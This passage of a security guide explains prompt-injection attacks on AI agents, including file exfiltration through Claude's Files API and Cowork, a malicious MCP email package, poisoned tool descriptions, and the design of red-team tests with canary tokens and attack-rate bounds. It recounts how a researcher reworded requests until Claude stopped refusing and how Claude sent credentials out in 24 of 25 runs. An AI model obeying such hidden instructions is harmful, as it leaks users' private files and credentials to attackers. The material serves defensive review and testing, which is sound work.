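3. Claude runs code that uploads the file through the Files API with the attacker's key.
4. The network control sees a permitted destination and lets the request through.
5. The file appears in the attacker's account.

An attacker could steal several files of up to 30 MB each. The sandbox gave Claude a way to send data out, and another recent feature gave it access to private data by letting it search past conversations. Willison noted that Claude could also search the web and fetch pages with separate tools, but the sandbox let it send whole files to a service that stored them for the attacker.

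Rehberger's first attempt worked, but Claude then refused for a long time, partly because a key in plain text looked suspicious. He eventually disguised the request well enough to succeed again. The allowlist did not block any attempt that reached the upload, because the destination was always permitted.

Rehberger reported the problem on 25 October, and the reporting programme closed it within an hour as a model safety issue outside its scope. He objected that the fault lay in the default network settings and that security has to protect users from adversaries. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration* reports that, after he published his findings, Anthropic told him such flaws were in scope. By 30 October Anthropic had acknowledged a mistake in its process. Rehberger suggested that the sandbox should be able to reach only the logged-in user's account.

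### The same route in Claude Cowork

The route was still open when Anthropic released Claude Cowork in January 2026. Cowork is an agent for general office work that runs on a user's computer and can access a folder the user selects. It runs code in a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer separate from the real one. PromptArmor published *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* two days after the release.

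In that demonstration, a user gives Cowork a folder of confidential property documents and uploads a Word file disguised as a skill. Hidden text in the file gets Claude to upload the largest document it can find, a loan estimate, to the attacker's Anthropic account. The estimate contains financial figures and partial social security numbers. Cowork never asks for human approval.

PromptArmor ran this attack on Claude Haiku, Anthropic's weakest model line. In a test with a different scenario, it got Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model, to upload customer records by the same route.

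The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch* raises the question of whether security received enough attention, given Anthropic's statement that it had built Cowork in a week and a half. Speed is at most part of the explanation, because Rehberger had reported the flaw less than three months earlier, in the code environment that Cowork inherited. The flaw provided a way to send data out, and Cowork added access to the user's own files. A team that reviewed only what was new in Cowork would have looked at the folder access and missed that the older flaw exposed those files to theft.

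Apostol (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*, reported on 16 January that Anthropic planned to update the virtual machine. The route also remained usable in Claude's ordinary chat product. On 18 March, Luz (2026), in *Three Vulnerabilities, One Click*, described a chain of flaws that started with a link and let an attacker steal a user's conversation history. Nearly five months after Rehberger's report, Oasis Security's *Claude.ai Prompt Injection to Data Exfiltration* identified the Files API as the route by which the data left. The attack worked in a default session with no connected tools. Oasis Security's *Claudy Day* reports that Anthropic had by then fixed the prompt injection and was still working on the other flaws.

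### An allowed domain is a grant of capability

Anthropic later published its own account of the Cowork flaw, *How we contain Claude across products*, which credits an outside report without naming its source. It explains that Cowork had to reach `api.anthropic.com` to function. A proxy, a program that network traffic passes through, compared each request's destination with the allowlist. The stolen files were going to a permitted destination, so the proxy forwarded them.

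The fix was a second proxy inside the virtual machine that intercepts requests to Anthropic's API. It forwards a request only if the request carries the session token that Anthropic issued to that virtual machine. The difference shows in three requests that an injected instruction might cause:

| Request from the virtual machine | Old rule: destination only | New rule: destination and token |
|---|---|---|
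| To Anthropic's API with the session's own token | Allowed | Allowed |
| To Anthropic's API with the attacker's key | Allowed | Blocked |
| To the attacker's own server | Blocked | Blocked |

The new proxy also blocks headers (extra fields in a request) that could make Anthropic's servers fetch something for the sandbox. Anthropic put the proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers could not distinguish Cowork requests from those of any other customer. The fix resembles what Rehberger suggested in October. Anthropic describes it only for Cowork and mentions no equivalent change to the chat product.

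The engineers used to think of the allowlist as a filter on destinations and now describe it as a "capability grant". InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) makes the same point, that an entry on the list gives access to every function reachable through that domain. A domain can serve many customers, and an attacker may be one of them.

Suppose the shop allows its agent's environment to contact a large cloud storage company, because the shop keeps its product photographs there. The attacker can rent storage from the same company. If both accounts use the same domain, the new entry also lets the agent upload customer records to the attacker's storage. Before adding the entry, the shop would need to know which operations the domain offers, whether any can write data, and which credentials its environment will let through. If only the shop's read-only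 credential can pass, the entry lets the agent do little more than fetch photographs.

The incident only partly supports Anthropic's further claim that the software a company builds itself is often its weakest layer. Anthropic reasons that the standard isolation tools worked and the custom proxy failed. But the proxy applied its rule correctly, and the mistake was in what the rule allowed. A well-tested commercial proxy with the same rule would have forwarded the same files. Willison's probing had suggested that the chat product used Envoy, a widely used open-source proxy, and Rehberger's upload passed through there too.

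The default network option that Rehberger examined was called "Package managers only", but its list of allowed domains also included Anthropic's API. He thought users might take the name as a sign of safety, and suspected that other domains on the list allowed similar attacks. Anthropic's help page, *Create and edit files with Claude*, recommends that cautious organisations start with network access off, then allow package managers, and add other domains only as needed. It also warns that MCP connections can still communicate when network access is off. For Team plans, the page states in one place that network access is off by default and in another that it is on, so an administrator has to check the setting itself.

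### How the features reached users and who found the flaws

Anthropic released both of its features in stages. Notion held back part of its release but announced the main agent without a preview.

| Feature | How it reached users | First public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Notion 3.0 agent | General release on 18 September 2025, with scheduled agents to follow | CodeIntegrity, one day later |
| Claude file creation | Optional preview on some paid plans from 9 September 2025, and general release on paid plans from 21 October | Rehberger, in late October |
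| Claude Cowork | Research preview in January 2026 | PromptArmor, two days later |

The agents that Notion held back can run on a schedule or in response to an event, with nobody watching. The Decoder described them as part of the release, but Notion said in its announcement that they were coming soon. Delaying them was sensible, although the attack that Raghuram demonstrated needed only the agent that Notion had already released.

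Anthropic's preview lasted six weeks. Users had to turn the feature on, which limited how many people were exposed. Yet `api.anthropic.com` was on the published allowlist from the first day and stayed there after general release. Anthropic said it had conducted red-teaming, meaning deliberate attacks on its own product, and other security tests. It has not published what those tests covered, so outsiders cannot know whether the testers missed the route or found it and judged the risk acceptable.

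Neither company has described comparing the new feature with a control group. Such a comparison would probably have missed flaws that appear only under attack. Anthropic notes that even the log of a real theft would show only a successful, authorised API call.

Outside researchers made all the public demonstrations described here. The companies' own reviews may also find flaws, but a company rarely announces a flaw that it removed before release. Some of the outside researchers have a commercial reason to publicise flaws. PromptArmor, for example, sells a service that monitors AI products for such weaknesses. But the companies' fixes confirm that the flaws described here were real.

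The demonstrations cannot show how often such attacks happen or succeed. None of the researchers reported a theft from a real customer or said how many attempts failed before one succeeded. Rehberger mentioned a long run of refusals but gave no count. The two products were also chosen because researchers had found flaws in them, so they cannot show what share of new agent features contain a similar route for data theft. Estimating that share would require running the same tests on a sample of releases chosen without regard to known flaws.

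## Reviewing a change before anyone uses it

In Notion 3.0 and Claude Cowork, the stolen data left through a part of the product that neither company was announcing. A reviewer therefore has to compare the whole agent before a change with the whole agent after it, and cannot inspect the new part alone. The review can run as follows:

1. The developer writes an entry for the new or altered tool in the agent's capability manifest, a versioned list of its tools with the data each can read, the effects it can have and the destinations it can reach.
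2. A script compares the proposed manifest with the current one.
3. The script lists every data-theft path that exists only in the proposed version.
4. The reviewer lists every new way in which the agent could change something.
5. For each path and each effect, the reviewer either blocks it or records who accepted it and why.
6. Until step 5 is complete, the application does not offer the tool to the model.

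In its August 2026 guide for enterprises, OpenAI similarly recommends that companies treat meaningful changes to a tool's actions or schema as relevant to security, and keep newly exposed actions switched off until the responsible owner has reviewed them. It gives the example of a read-only connector that gains a write action or a new destination in an update. OpenAI also tells teams to review each tool alone and in combination with others. It warns that combining sensitive data with external sending creates a route for disclosure, and that combining a command shell with unrestricted network access can bypass higher-level controls. OpenAI gives no data on how well these measures work in practice.

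### The manifest entry for fetch_url

In the shop's case, a developer wants to add `fetch_url` to the agent that summarises tickets. The proposed entry could look like this:

```yaml
tool: fetch_url
version: 1.0.0
owner: support engineering
runs_on: the shop's own server
reads: public web pages; code refuses internal addresses
changes: nothing at the shop; may trigger one-click links elsewhere
sends_to: any public web server
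credentials: none
labels: [U, O]
definition_hash: sha256:4b1e...
code_hash: sha256:9c07...
approved_for: []
```

The empty list in the last line keeps the tool off, as long as the application loads only tools approved for the agent. The two hashes, one of the tool's definition and one of its code, let the application detect later changes to either.

Filling in the entry can expose a problem. Because `fetch_url` runs on the shop's server, it might be able to open internal pages that outsiders cannot reach. If the code did not refuse internal addresses, the tool would also need a P, and the agent would have 3 × 4 × 1 = 12 paths instead of nine.

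The comparison of the two manifests then gives the reviewer this:

| | Current version | Proposed version |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted sources (U) | `read_ticket`, `read_reviews` | `read_ticket`, `read_reviews`, `fetch_url` |
| Private sources (P) | `read_ticket`, `look_up_order`, `read_staff_notes` | No change |
| Outbound channels (O) | None | `fetch_url` |
| Data-theft paths | 2 × 3 × 0 = 0 | 3 × 3 × 1 = 9 |
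| State-changing effects | None | Opening a link may trigger an action on another site |

`fetch_url`, in the last row, can trigger an action even though it seems only to read, so this row is easy to miss. Some links cancel a booking or confirm a request as soon as anyone opens them, and a customer may paste one into a ticket.

For effects like this, OpenAI suggests asking for the most consequential outcome that the agent can complete before somebody else has to make a decision. Its example is an agent that processes invoices and notices that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to expire. The agent is allowed to pay that vendor and the amount is within its limit, so it renews the subscription, which commits the company to a contract nobody had authorised. A reviewer could miss this risk if the manifest entry listed the effect only as "makes payments" instead of "makes payments,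 including ones that renew contracts".

*MCP Colors* (Willison, 2025) describes a simpler labelling scheme, proposed by Tim Kellogg before OpenAI's guide. A team marks a tool red if it exposes the agent to untrusted instructions and blue if it performs an action that an attacker should not be able to trigger, then avoids mixing the colours in one agent. Labelling tools this way takes less work than writing a manifest, but it doesn't list paths, so a team that has to mix colours cannot see which combinations it is accepting.

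A team can run the comparison automatically in its existing release pipeline. AWS's *AGENTOPS03-BP02 Implement CI/CD pipelines tailored to agentic system deployment (AgentOps)* places a security scan between evaluation and deployment. The scan covers prompt injection and the scope of the agent's access permissions. Checking permissions alone would let `fetch_url` pass, because opening a public web page needs no credentials.

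### Ways to block a path

All nine of the new paths end in `fetch_url`, so a measure applied there affects every one of them. A measure applied to one private source affects only three. The shop has five main options:

| Measure | Paths left | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Leave `fetch_url` out | 0 | Employees open customers' links themselves |
| Split the work between two sessions | 0 in each | The shop has to build and maintain a safe handover |
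| Restrict destinations | 9, to far fewer places | Most links that customers paste stop working |
| Remove `read_staff_notes` | 6 | Summaries leave out what staff know about the customer |
| Require approval for each request | 9, each with a pause | Employees' time and attention |

Leaving the tool out deserves more consideration than it usually gets. If only a few tickets a day contain a link, the tool saves an employee a few clicks but adds nine new paths. Without it, the employee opens the links on their own computer, which can still be harmful, but that computer does not act on instructions written on a web page.

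The shop splits the work by giving `fetch_url` to a separate session that has no private data, so neither session has a complete path. If the model in the ticket session writes the address for the web session to open, it can put staff notes in it, and opening the address would send the notes out. Ordinary code should instead extract the links from the ticket and pass them on exactly as the customer wrote them. The two sessions also must not share memory.

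Returning a summary of the web page to the ticket session doesn't create a path for data theft, because that session cannot send anything out. But the summary can still contain an attacker's instructions and distort the draft reply. Anthropic warns of this in systems with several agents. A sub-agent that returns a few structured facts can shield the main agent from raw text, but if the main agent trusts the sub-agent's output more than it would trust the page itself, the attacker has a new way to influence it.

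Restricting destinations suits tools with a narrow purpose. If employees mostly need parcel tracking, the shop can allow only its three carriers' sites. The formula still gives nine paths, but the attacker now has to collect the data through a carrier's site. That may be possible, since allowing a domain allows every function behind it. The shop could also have its code refuse any address that does not appear word for word in the open ticket, which stops an agent from adding staff notes to the end of an address. An attacker who lists many links in a ticket can still learn a little from which ones the agent opens, so the code should also limit the number of requests.

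Removing access to private data cannot reduce the number of paths to zero here, because the agent has to read the ticket, which is private. Removing the staff notes leaves 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 paths. Limiting `look_up_order` to the customer whose ticket is open doesn't change the number of paths, but it reduces the possible damage.

The measures also work well together. If the team removes the staff notes, limits order records to one customer and limits destinations to three carriers, the six remaining paths expose little data to few destinations. Someone could reasonably accept those paths, and the manifest should then record who accepted them, why, when the acceptance expires and which changes would reopen the question, such as a new tool, wider data access or more autonomy. Someone responsible for the data at risk should make this decision, because the new tool's developer has an interest in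 releasing it. Anyone who later reviews the release can then see whether the team knew about a path and who accepted it.

### How far approval can be trusted

Requiring approval leaves every function in place, but people may pay less attention to each prompt the more of them they see. Anthropic reports that this happened with its coding agent, Claude Code, which at first could read files freely but had to ask before it wrote a file, ran a command or used the network. Users approved about 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's usage data.

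The 93% approval rate shows how rarely an employee has reason to refuse a request, and somebody who has approved fifty tracking pages in a row is unlikely to read the next one carefully. The figure doesn't measure errors, since most of the requests were presumably harmless and deserved approval, and Anthropic does not report how many harmful ones people let through.

Anthropic cut Claude Code's approval prompts by 84% by setting limits within which the agent can act without asking. It can read files and write to the user's workspace, but network access is blocked by default. In the shop's case, the application could open carriers' pages without asking and require approval for all other sites.

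OpenAI advises companies to include the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination in approval prompts, not only the name of a familiar service. An employee learns almost nothing from "Allow fetch_url?" but has a fair chance of stopping a data theft if the prompt reads "Send 900 characters, including staff notes on another customer, to a site that the shop has never contacted?"

Approval also has to come before the effect. Notion's image leak showed this, and Anthropic got it wrong in another way. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the most direct case, a developer downloaded a project whose settings file contained a command. Claude Code read the settings during start-up and ran the command before asking whether the developer trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed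 this by leaving such files unread until the user has answered.

An approval prompt doesn't help if the attacker has already deceived the person who would answer it. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher emailed an employee a prompt to run in Claude Code. It looked like routine setup work but included an instruction to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the environment can stop such an attack, namely network controls that block the upload and file boundaries that keep the credentials out of reach. The shop should therefore not count approval as a block on any path that could expose every customer's records.

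### When the publisher changes the tool

The review described so far is for tools that the shop controls. A tool from an outside publisher can change after the review. This happened in September 2025 with `postmark-mcp`, a package that let agents send email through the delivery service Postmark. The security company Koi found that the package's first 15 versions worked as described, but version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to the developer's server. Koi called the package the first malicious MCP server found in real use.

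The package's developer had copied Postmark's official code from GitHub and published it under the same name on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. Postmark later said it had never published its MCP server on npm, so a reviewer who had checked the publisher could have rejected the package at version 1.0.0.

According to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025), the developer uploaded `postmark-mcp` on 15 September and released the malicious version on 17 September. The 15 clean versions therefore covered about two days, so the number of versions was not evidence of long use. Koi suggests that the tool had earned trust over a long time and warns that such a tool can be legitimate for months before it turns malicious, but the dates do not support this in this case.

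The scale of the theft is uncertain too. Koi reported 1,500 downloads a week, assumed that a fifth were in active use, and guessed from this that 300 organisations were leaking 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. Paubox, a company that sells secure email, gives 1,643 downloads in total. The two download figures are compatible if the package was available for little more than a week, and OSV, a public database of software flaws, lists it as malicious by 26 September (*MAL-2025-47604*, 2025). Neither figure measures how many emails the developer received. Koi also sells a product that blocks such packages, so it has a reason to emphasise the danger.

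The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi got in touch, as The Hacker News (2025) also reports. Deletion stopped new downloads but left installed copies running, so teams with version 1.0.16 still had to remove it and replace every password or key that had passed through their email.

### Pinning and re-approval

A team that had fixed its copy at version 1.0.15 would have avoided the theft. The usual method is to pin the tool by its hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file and that changes if anyone alters even one character. It works in four steps:

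1. On approval, the team stores one hash of the tool's definition, meaning the name, description and schema that the model receives, and another of its code.
2. Each time the application loads the tool, it computes both hashes again.
3. If either differs from the stored value, the application refuses to load the tool.
4. A reviewer compares the new text or code with the old and repeats the review for the difference.

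Hashes of both the tool's definition and its code are necessary. According to Koi, version 1.0.16 added the blind copy and changed nothing else, so a hash of the definition alone would still have matched. The code hash also has to cover the other packages that the tool loads, because a harmful line can arrive in those too. A version number gives weaker protection than a hash, since on some systems a publisher can reuse an old number for new code.

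The drawback of pinning is that security fixes no longer install automatically and each update waits for a reviewer. If the reviewer approves updates as routinely as Claude Code's users approved prompts, pinning only delays the malicious version by a day or two. Comparing two versions is at least quicker than reading a whole package, and in `postmark-mcp` the comparison would have shown one new line containing an unfamiliar email address.

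A team can hash the definition of a remotely hosted tool but never sees its code, so pinning the definition can't detect changes to the code. Anthropic continually reviews the tools in its own directory and recommends treating any other remote tool as untrusted and running it on fake data first. That trial is evidence only of how the tool behaves that day, because the publisher can change the code later. If a remote tool will handle sensitive records, it is safer to host a copy of its code, where the publisher permits it.

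### What the Model Context Protocol offers

The current version of the MCP specification, dated 28 July 2026, includes several features that help a team detect changes. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) describes how an application can open a long-lived connection to a server and ask to be notified whenever the server's list of tools changes. Each list now also comes with a suggested lifetime in milliseconds. For example, if the lifetime is 3,600,000, the application can reuse the list for an hour before asking again.

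These features help an honest publisher's customers avoid using an outdated list, but they don't protect against a dishonest publisher, who can send no notification. Notifications also cover only changes to the list of tools, so a change to the server's code that made it copy every email would not trigger one. Notifications can also be lost, because the new version no longer redelivers messages that were lost when a connection broke. An application should therefore fetch the list again after every interruption and compare the hashes itself.

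Two smaller changes make that comparison more reliable. Servers should return their tools in a fixed order, which keeps a hash of the whole list stable, and the list may no longer vary from one connection to the next. The reviewer and the running agent should then receive the same definitions, but this too depends on the server following the specification. In the new version, every request carries the client's identity (Model Context Protocol, 2026), which a dishonest publisher could use to send a clean list to a reviewer's scanner and a different one to the production agent. The application that runs the agent should therefore do the hash check.

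The protocol also lets publishers describe their tools' risks through annotations. A March blog post (Model Context Protocol, 2026) lists four yes-or-no hints: whether the tool only reads, whether its changes can be destructive, whether it is safe to repeat a call, and whether it deals with the outside world. If a tool has no annotations, an application should assume that it can make destructive changes, is unsafe to repeat and has contact with the outside world. The hints are not guaranteed to describe the tool's real behaviour, and applications must treat them as untrusted unless they trust the server.

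Even truthful annotations would not have solved the shop's problem. An honest publisher would mark `fetch_url` as read-only, because it changes nothing in its environment. But `fetch_url` is also the agent's only outbound channel, and if the shop's application let all read-only tools run without approval, the agent could use that channel unchecked. None of the four hints corresponds to the label P, and the hint for contact with the outside world could mean either U or O.

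MCPProxy's *Deep Dive* (2026), by a vendor of software that sits between agents and MCP servers, describes a proposal for three more hints: whether a tool can access private data, whether it can send data out, and whether its effects can be undone. The first two would supply most of what a script needs to count paths. The Model Context Protocol group that works on annotations still lists a related proposal on trust and sensitivity as a draft. The group is also considering annotations that could change from one call to the next, which would make a label recorded at review time less reliable. For now, a team has to assign its own labels, and it will probably still have to after these questions are settled.

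### Tools that are malicious from the start

Pinning keeps a tool as it was when it was reviewed, so it doesn't help if the tool was already malicious. Two 2026 research projects, by overlapping teams centred on Duke University, tested how well automatic scanners find such tools. One project hid the malicious part in the tool's code, and the other put it in the description.

In *MalTool*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) used language models to write harmful code. A program ran each result to confirm that it did the intended damage, and rejected any that too closely resembled earlier ones. The team produced 100 tools for each of 13 kinds of harm, including stealing files, deleting records and using up computing power. They then hid this code in 5,727 real tools that otherwise worked normally. Commercial models wrote such code despite their safety training, and a working malicious tool cost between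 one and four US cents.

Hu and colleagues then ran six scanners on the altered tools and on 1,147 repositories of real tools that they took to be harmless. The results for tools that upload the user's local files show the trade-off. The last column combines the results that the researchers give for each category of tool:

| Scanner | Malicious tools missed | Harmless repositories flagged |
|---|---|---|
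| VirusTotal, a general malware service | 99% | 0% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner, built for agent tools | 20% | Under 1% |
| All six together, counting any alarm | 7.5% | About 66% |

A team that used all six would have to investigate two out of three harmless repositories. Two of the researchers examined 200 of the flagged tools by hand and found no malicious behaviour in any, so most of those alarms were probably false.

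The researchers conclude that existing scanners are of limited use. That seems a little harsh for data theft, where the Cisco scanner caught four out of five altered tools with hardly any false alarms. It did far worse on other harms and missed 90% of the altered tools that searched for stored passwords and keys. The results may also overstate how well the scanners work, because the researchers did not try to evade them, while a real attacker can test a tool against a public scanner before publishing it. A scan takes little enough effort to run on every outside tool, but a clean result should not remove any path from the reviewer's list.

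A malicious tool of this kind can read files that the agent can read, but it does not receive the conversation unless the model passes it as an argument. In *ContextLeak*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed that a tool's name and description can be enough to make the model pass the conversation to it. They trained a language model to write names and descriptions, rewarding it when an agent chose the tool and copied its own context into the arguments. They trained on 800 simulated users and tested on 200 others.

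In the test, the agent chose the malicious tool for 92% of users when the target was the user's request, and it passed on the request almost word for word. When the target was the conversation history, it chose the tool for 89%. The descriptions also worked on models not used in the training, with rates of 60% for GPT-4.1, 81% for GPT-5-mini and 71% for GPT-5.1 when the target was the request. In a harder trial, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a set of 20 tools, one of them malicious, and chose the malicious one in 22 of 100 cases. The study has no figures for the stronger models released since.

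Four detectors that examine tool descriptions missed between 97% and 100% of these tools, whose descriptions read like ordinary documentation and contain no explicit command to steal anything. Jia and colleagues also tested three models trained to resist prompt injection and concluded that the ones that did resist had become worse at using tools. The evidence for this is thin. With one form of the training, the agent chose the malicious tool for 10% of users instead of 43%, while its rate of choosing the right tool in normal use fell only from 18% to 17%. The quality of its arguments did drop, from 3.55 to 2.57 on a ten-point scale, but a model that picks the right tool less than a fifth of the time is a poor basis for judging how protection affects tool use.

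Unlike these detectors, a human reviewer can compare the inputs a tool requests with those its job requires. A weather tool needs a place and a date, so the reviewer should reject a schema that includes a field for the whole conversation. The team can also limit each argument in code, for example by accepting only a place name of up to 60 characters. Jia and colleagues point out that such checks can interfere with legitimate use, since many tools need some context to work. The checks cannot help with a remotely hosted translation tool, which has to receive the full text. Such a tool keeps its O in the manifest, and the team has to block or accept the resulting paths like any others.

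## Attacking the new combination in a test environment

The review gave the shop a list of nine paths that `fetch_url` opens. Before any user gets the new version, the team attacks a copy of the agent to find out whether it would follow a hostile instruction along one of those paths, and whether the block that the reviewer chose works. In its enterprise guide, OpenAI treats tests of combined tools as security tests in their own right. It advises teams to hide harmful instructions in otherwise useful content, follow the path to the affected system, and confirm that a control limits the outcome.

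Suppose the shop restricts `fetch_url` to the sites of its three parcel carriers. Ordinary code around the tool enforces the restriction, whatever address the model requests.

### A copy with fake data

The test copy should match production in everything except its data. The team uses the same model, system prompt and tool code, and checks their hashes against the manifest. It also keeps the real display for summaries, since a rendered image or a link preview can leak data without any tool call. All the records are invented, no credential works outside the test, and the network is closed except for a few servers that the team runs, one of which stands in for the attacker's server.

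Each private source gets its own canary token. A staff note on an invented customer, Ada Fenn, might contain the reference SN-58213-HQ, while her order record contains a different one. If SN-58213-HQ appears in the log of the attacker's server, data has left the agent, and it came from `read_staff_notes`. Using new tokens for each run also makes it possible to identify which attack worked.

A search for the token can miss a theft, because the agent may encode the note or paraphrase it and leave the token out. The team should therefore also search for a distinctive fact from the note, and read in full any request longer than a normal tracking link. The token should look like something the shop would really store, because an agent that recognises a test may behave better than it would with customers. Anthropic has seen a Claude model work out which benchmark it was running on.

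### One test for fetch_url

This test covers the path from `read_ticket` through `read_staff_notes` to `fetch_url`:

1. The tester opens the late-parcel ticket described earlier, in the name of a second invented customer. It tells the agent to read the notes on Ada Fenn and open an address on the attacker's server with those notes attached.
2. The tester asks the agent for a summary, in the words that employees normally use.
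3. The application logs every tool call that the model requests, before any control acts on it. A `fetch_url` request that contains Ada Fenn's notes counts as an attempt.
4. The control compares the destination with the three carriers' sites and logs whether it allowed or refused the call.
5. The tester searches the attacker's server log for the token.
6. The tester clears the agent's memory, starts a new session and repeats the test, then goes on to other wordings of the ticket.

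The team should keep the three logs separate because each is used to answer a different question. OpenAI likewise advises companies to keep evidence of both what the agent attempted and what happened.

| Agent requested the call | Control | Token on attacker's server | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Not used | No | The model resisted, and the control remains untested |
| Yes | Refused the call | No | The model gave way, and the control worked |
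| Yes | Allowed the call | Yes | The path is open |
| No | Not used | Yes | Data left through a channel missing from the manifest |

A team that records only whether data arrived would report the first two rows as the same pass. If the model resists in every run, the control never has to act, and the team doesn't learn whether it works. The team should also test the control without the model, by sending it requests directly. One request goes to the attacker's server, another to an address that only begins with a carrier's name, and a third to a carrier's page that redirects to the attacker's server. Ordinary code gives the same answer to the same request every time, so a few dozen well-chosen requests test the control better than thousands of repeats.

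One of those requests should go to a permitted site with Ada Fenn's notes attached. The control will allow it, and the token will appear in the log of the team's imitation carrier site. This result doesn't show whether an attacker could collect the notes from a real carrier, but it gives the team a reason to add the stricter rule from the review, which has the code reject any address that does not appear word for word in the ticket.

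The other eight paths need the same treatment. For those that start with a web page, the testers put the hostile text on the imitation carrier site, perhaps in a reference field that a real sender could fill in. They should also have a script send a token to the attacker's server and check that the alarm goes off, because a broken log would show no leaks even if there were some.

### The same attacks on the old version

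Running the same attacks on the old version separates what `fetch_url` adds from weaknesses that the agent already had. Suppose the ticket attack gives these results:

| Result in 300 runs | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Agent read Ada Fenn's notes because the ticket told it to | 21 | 24 |
| Agent requested an outbound call containing the notes | 0 | 15 |
| Control refused the call | No call to refuse | 15 |
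| Token reached the attacker's server | 0 | 0 |

Chance could explain the difference between the 7% and 8% rates in the first row, so there is no sign that the new tool has made the agent easier to hijack. But the tool has given a hijacked agent somewhere to send the notes, and in 15 runs the agent tried to send them. The zero for the old version doesn't measure the model's resistance, because that version has no tool for sending the notes.

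The 21 runs on the old version also matter, because the agent didn't need to read another customer's notes in either version. Limiting `read_staff_notes` to the customer whose ticket is open would remove this weakness from both versions.

### What repeated attempts and clean results mean

An attacker can open more than one ticket. If an attack works with probability *p* on each try and the tries are independent, all *n* tries fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so

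chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

An attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of stealing data at least once from a shop that receives it 100 times.

The same reasoning gives an upper limit on the attack success rate when every attack fails. If the true rate were 1%, 300 attacks would all fail with probability 0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049, and a higher rate would make that even less likely. After 300 failed attacks and no successes, the team can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1%. For other numbers of attacks, dividing 3 by the number of attacks gives a good approximation of the 95% limit.

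Showing that an attack succeeds less than 1% of the time is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because at a 1% rate an attacker with 100 tries has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To show with 95% confidence that this chance is at most 5%, the team would need to establish a rate below about 0.05%, which takes about 5,840 tests without a successful attack. Testing nine paths this way would take more than 52,000 runs.

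The bound also covers only attacks like those in the test. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test of Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces approval prompts with an automatic check. An outside firm commissioned by Anthropic ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. If all 720 runs were independent, the bound would be about 0.4%. But ten runs of the same scenario have a lot in common, and counting only the scenarios raises the bound to about 4%. Johann Rehberger, who had found the Files API route in Claude, then tried a targeted attack, which worked roughly 60% to 80% of the time on a small sample. His result is consistent with both bounds, because they apply only to attacks like those in the 72 scenarios.

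### Published rates by number of attempts

Some of the system cards that developers publish with new models give attack success rates by number of attempts. Schneier on Security quotes the Claude Opus 5 card's figures for the first three models below. Anthropic's account of containment gives the figures for Opus 4.7, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives those for the older Opus 4.5, and VentureBeat reports those for Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface. The last column applies the formula to the single-attempt rate.

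| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | About 0.1% | 5–6% after 100 | 9.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% |

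The tests differ, so the rows can't be used to rank the models. In every row, however, the formula predicts more successes than the testers found, probably because a published rate averages over scenarios of unequal difficulty. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success in ten of 100 scenarios and no chance in the other 90. The average success rate is 1%, from which the formula predicts that 63% of the scenarios will be breached after 100 attempts on each. The true figure is about 10%, because only those ten scenarios can be breached. A team should therefore report results for each path separately, since an average over nine paths could hide one where a persistent attacker almost always succeeds.

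The formula may work better within a single scenario. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) tested an open model with only 1.5 billion parameters by having it summarise text that contained a planted tool call. Repeated attempts were nearly independent. The study reports a 99.6% chance of at least one success within ten attempts for varied prompts, and 93.6% for one prompt sent ten times. Varying the wording helps an attacker, so testers should vary it too, although one very small model is weak evidence about the large ones that companies use.

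The setting can matter as much as the model. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but in the graphical environment, Anthropic's added safeguards lowered the attack success rate after 200 attempts only from 78.6% to 57.1%. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports a similar pattern for Claude Haiku 5.5, whose remaining weakness on a Gray Swan benchmark was mostly in graphical computer use. The shop therefore cannot apply a system card's rate to its ticket agent.

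Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt-injection evaluation it includes. Gray Swan has since published its own comparison, the Frontier Hazard Tracker. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time, with Anthropic's models close behind, and Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. A team that runs an open model should expect many more attacks to succeed in its own tests than a team that uses one of the most resistant models.

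### Attackers who adapt

An attacker who can watch the agent's responses and revise the injected text succeeds far more often than one who sends fixed strings. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) measured the difference on 1,024 browsing tasks with seven agents. The original injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks. With up to 64 attempts, each building on the last, the rate rose to 30.66% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65.23% against GPT-5.5 and as much as 95.41% against the others.

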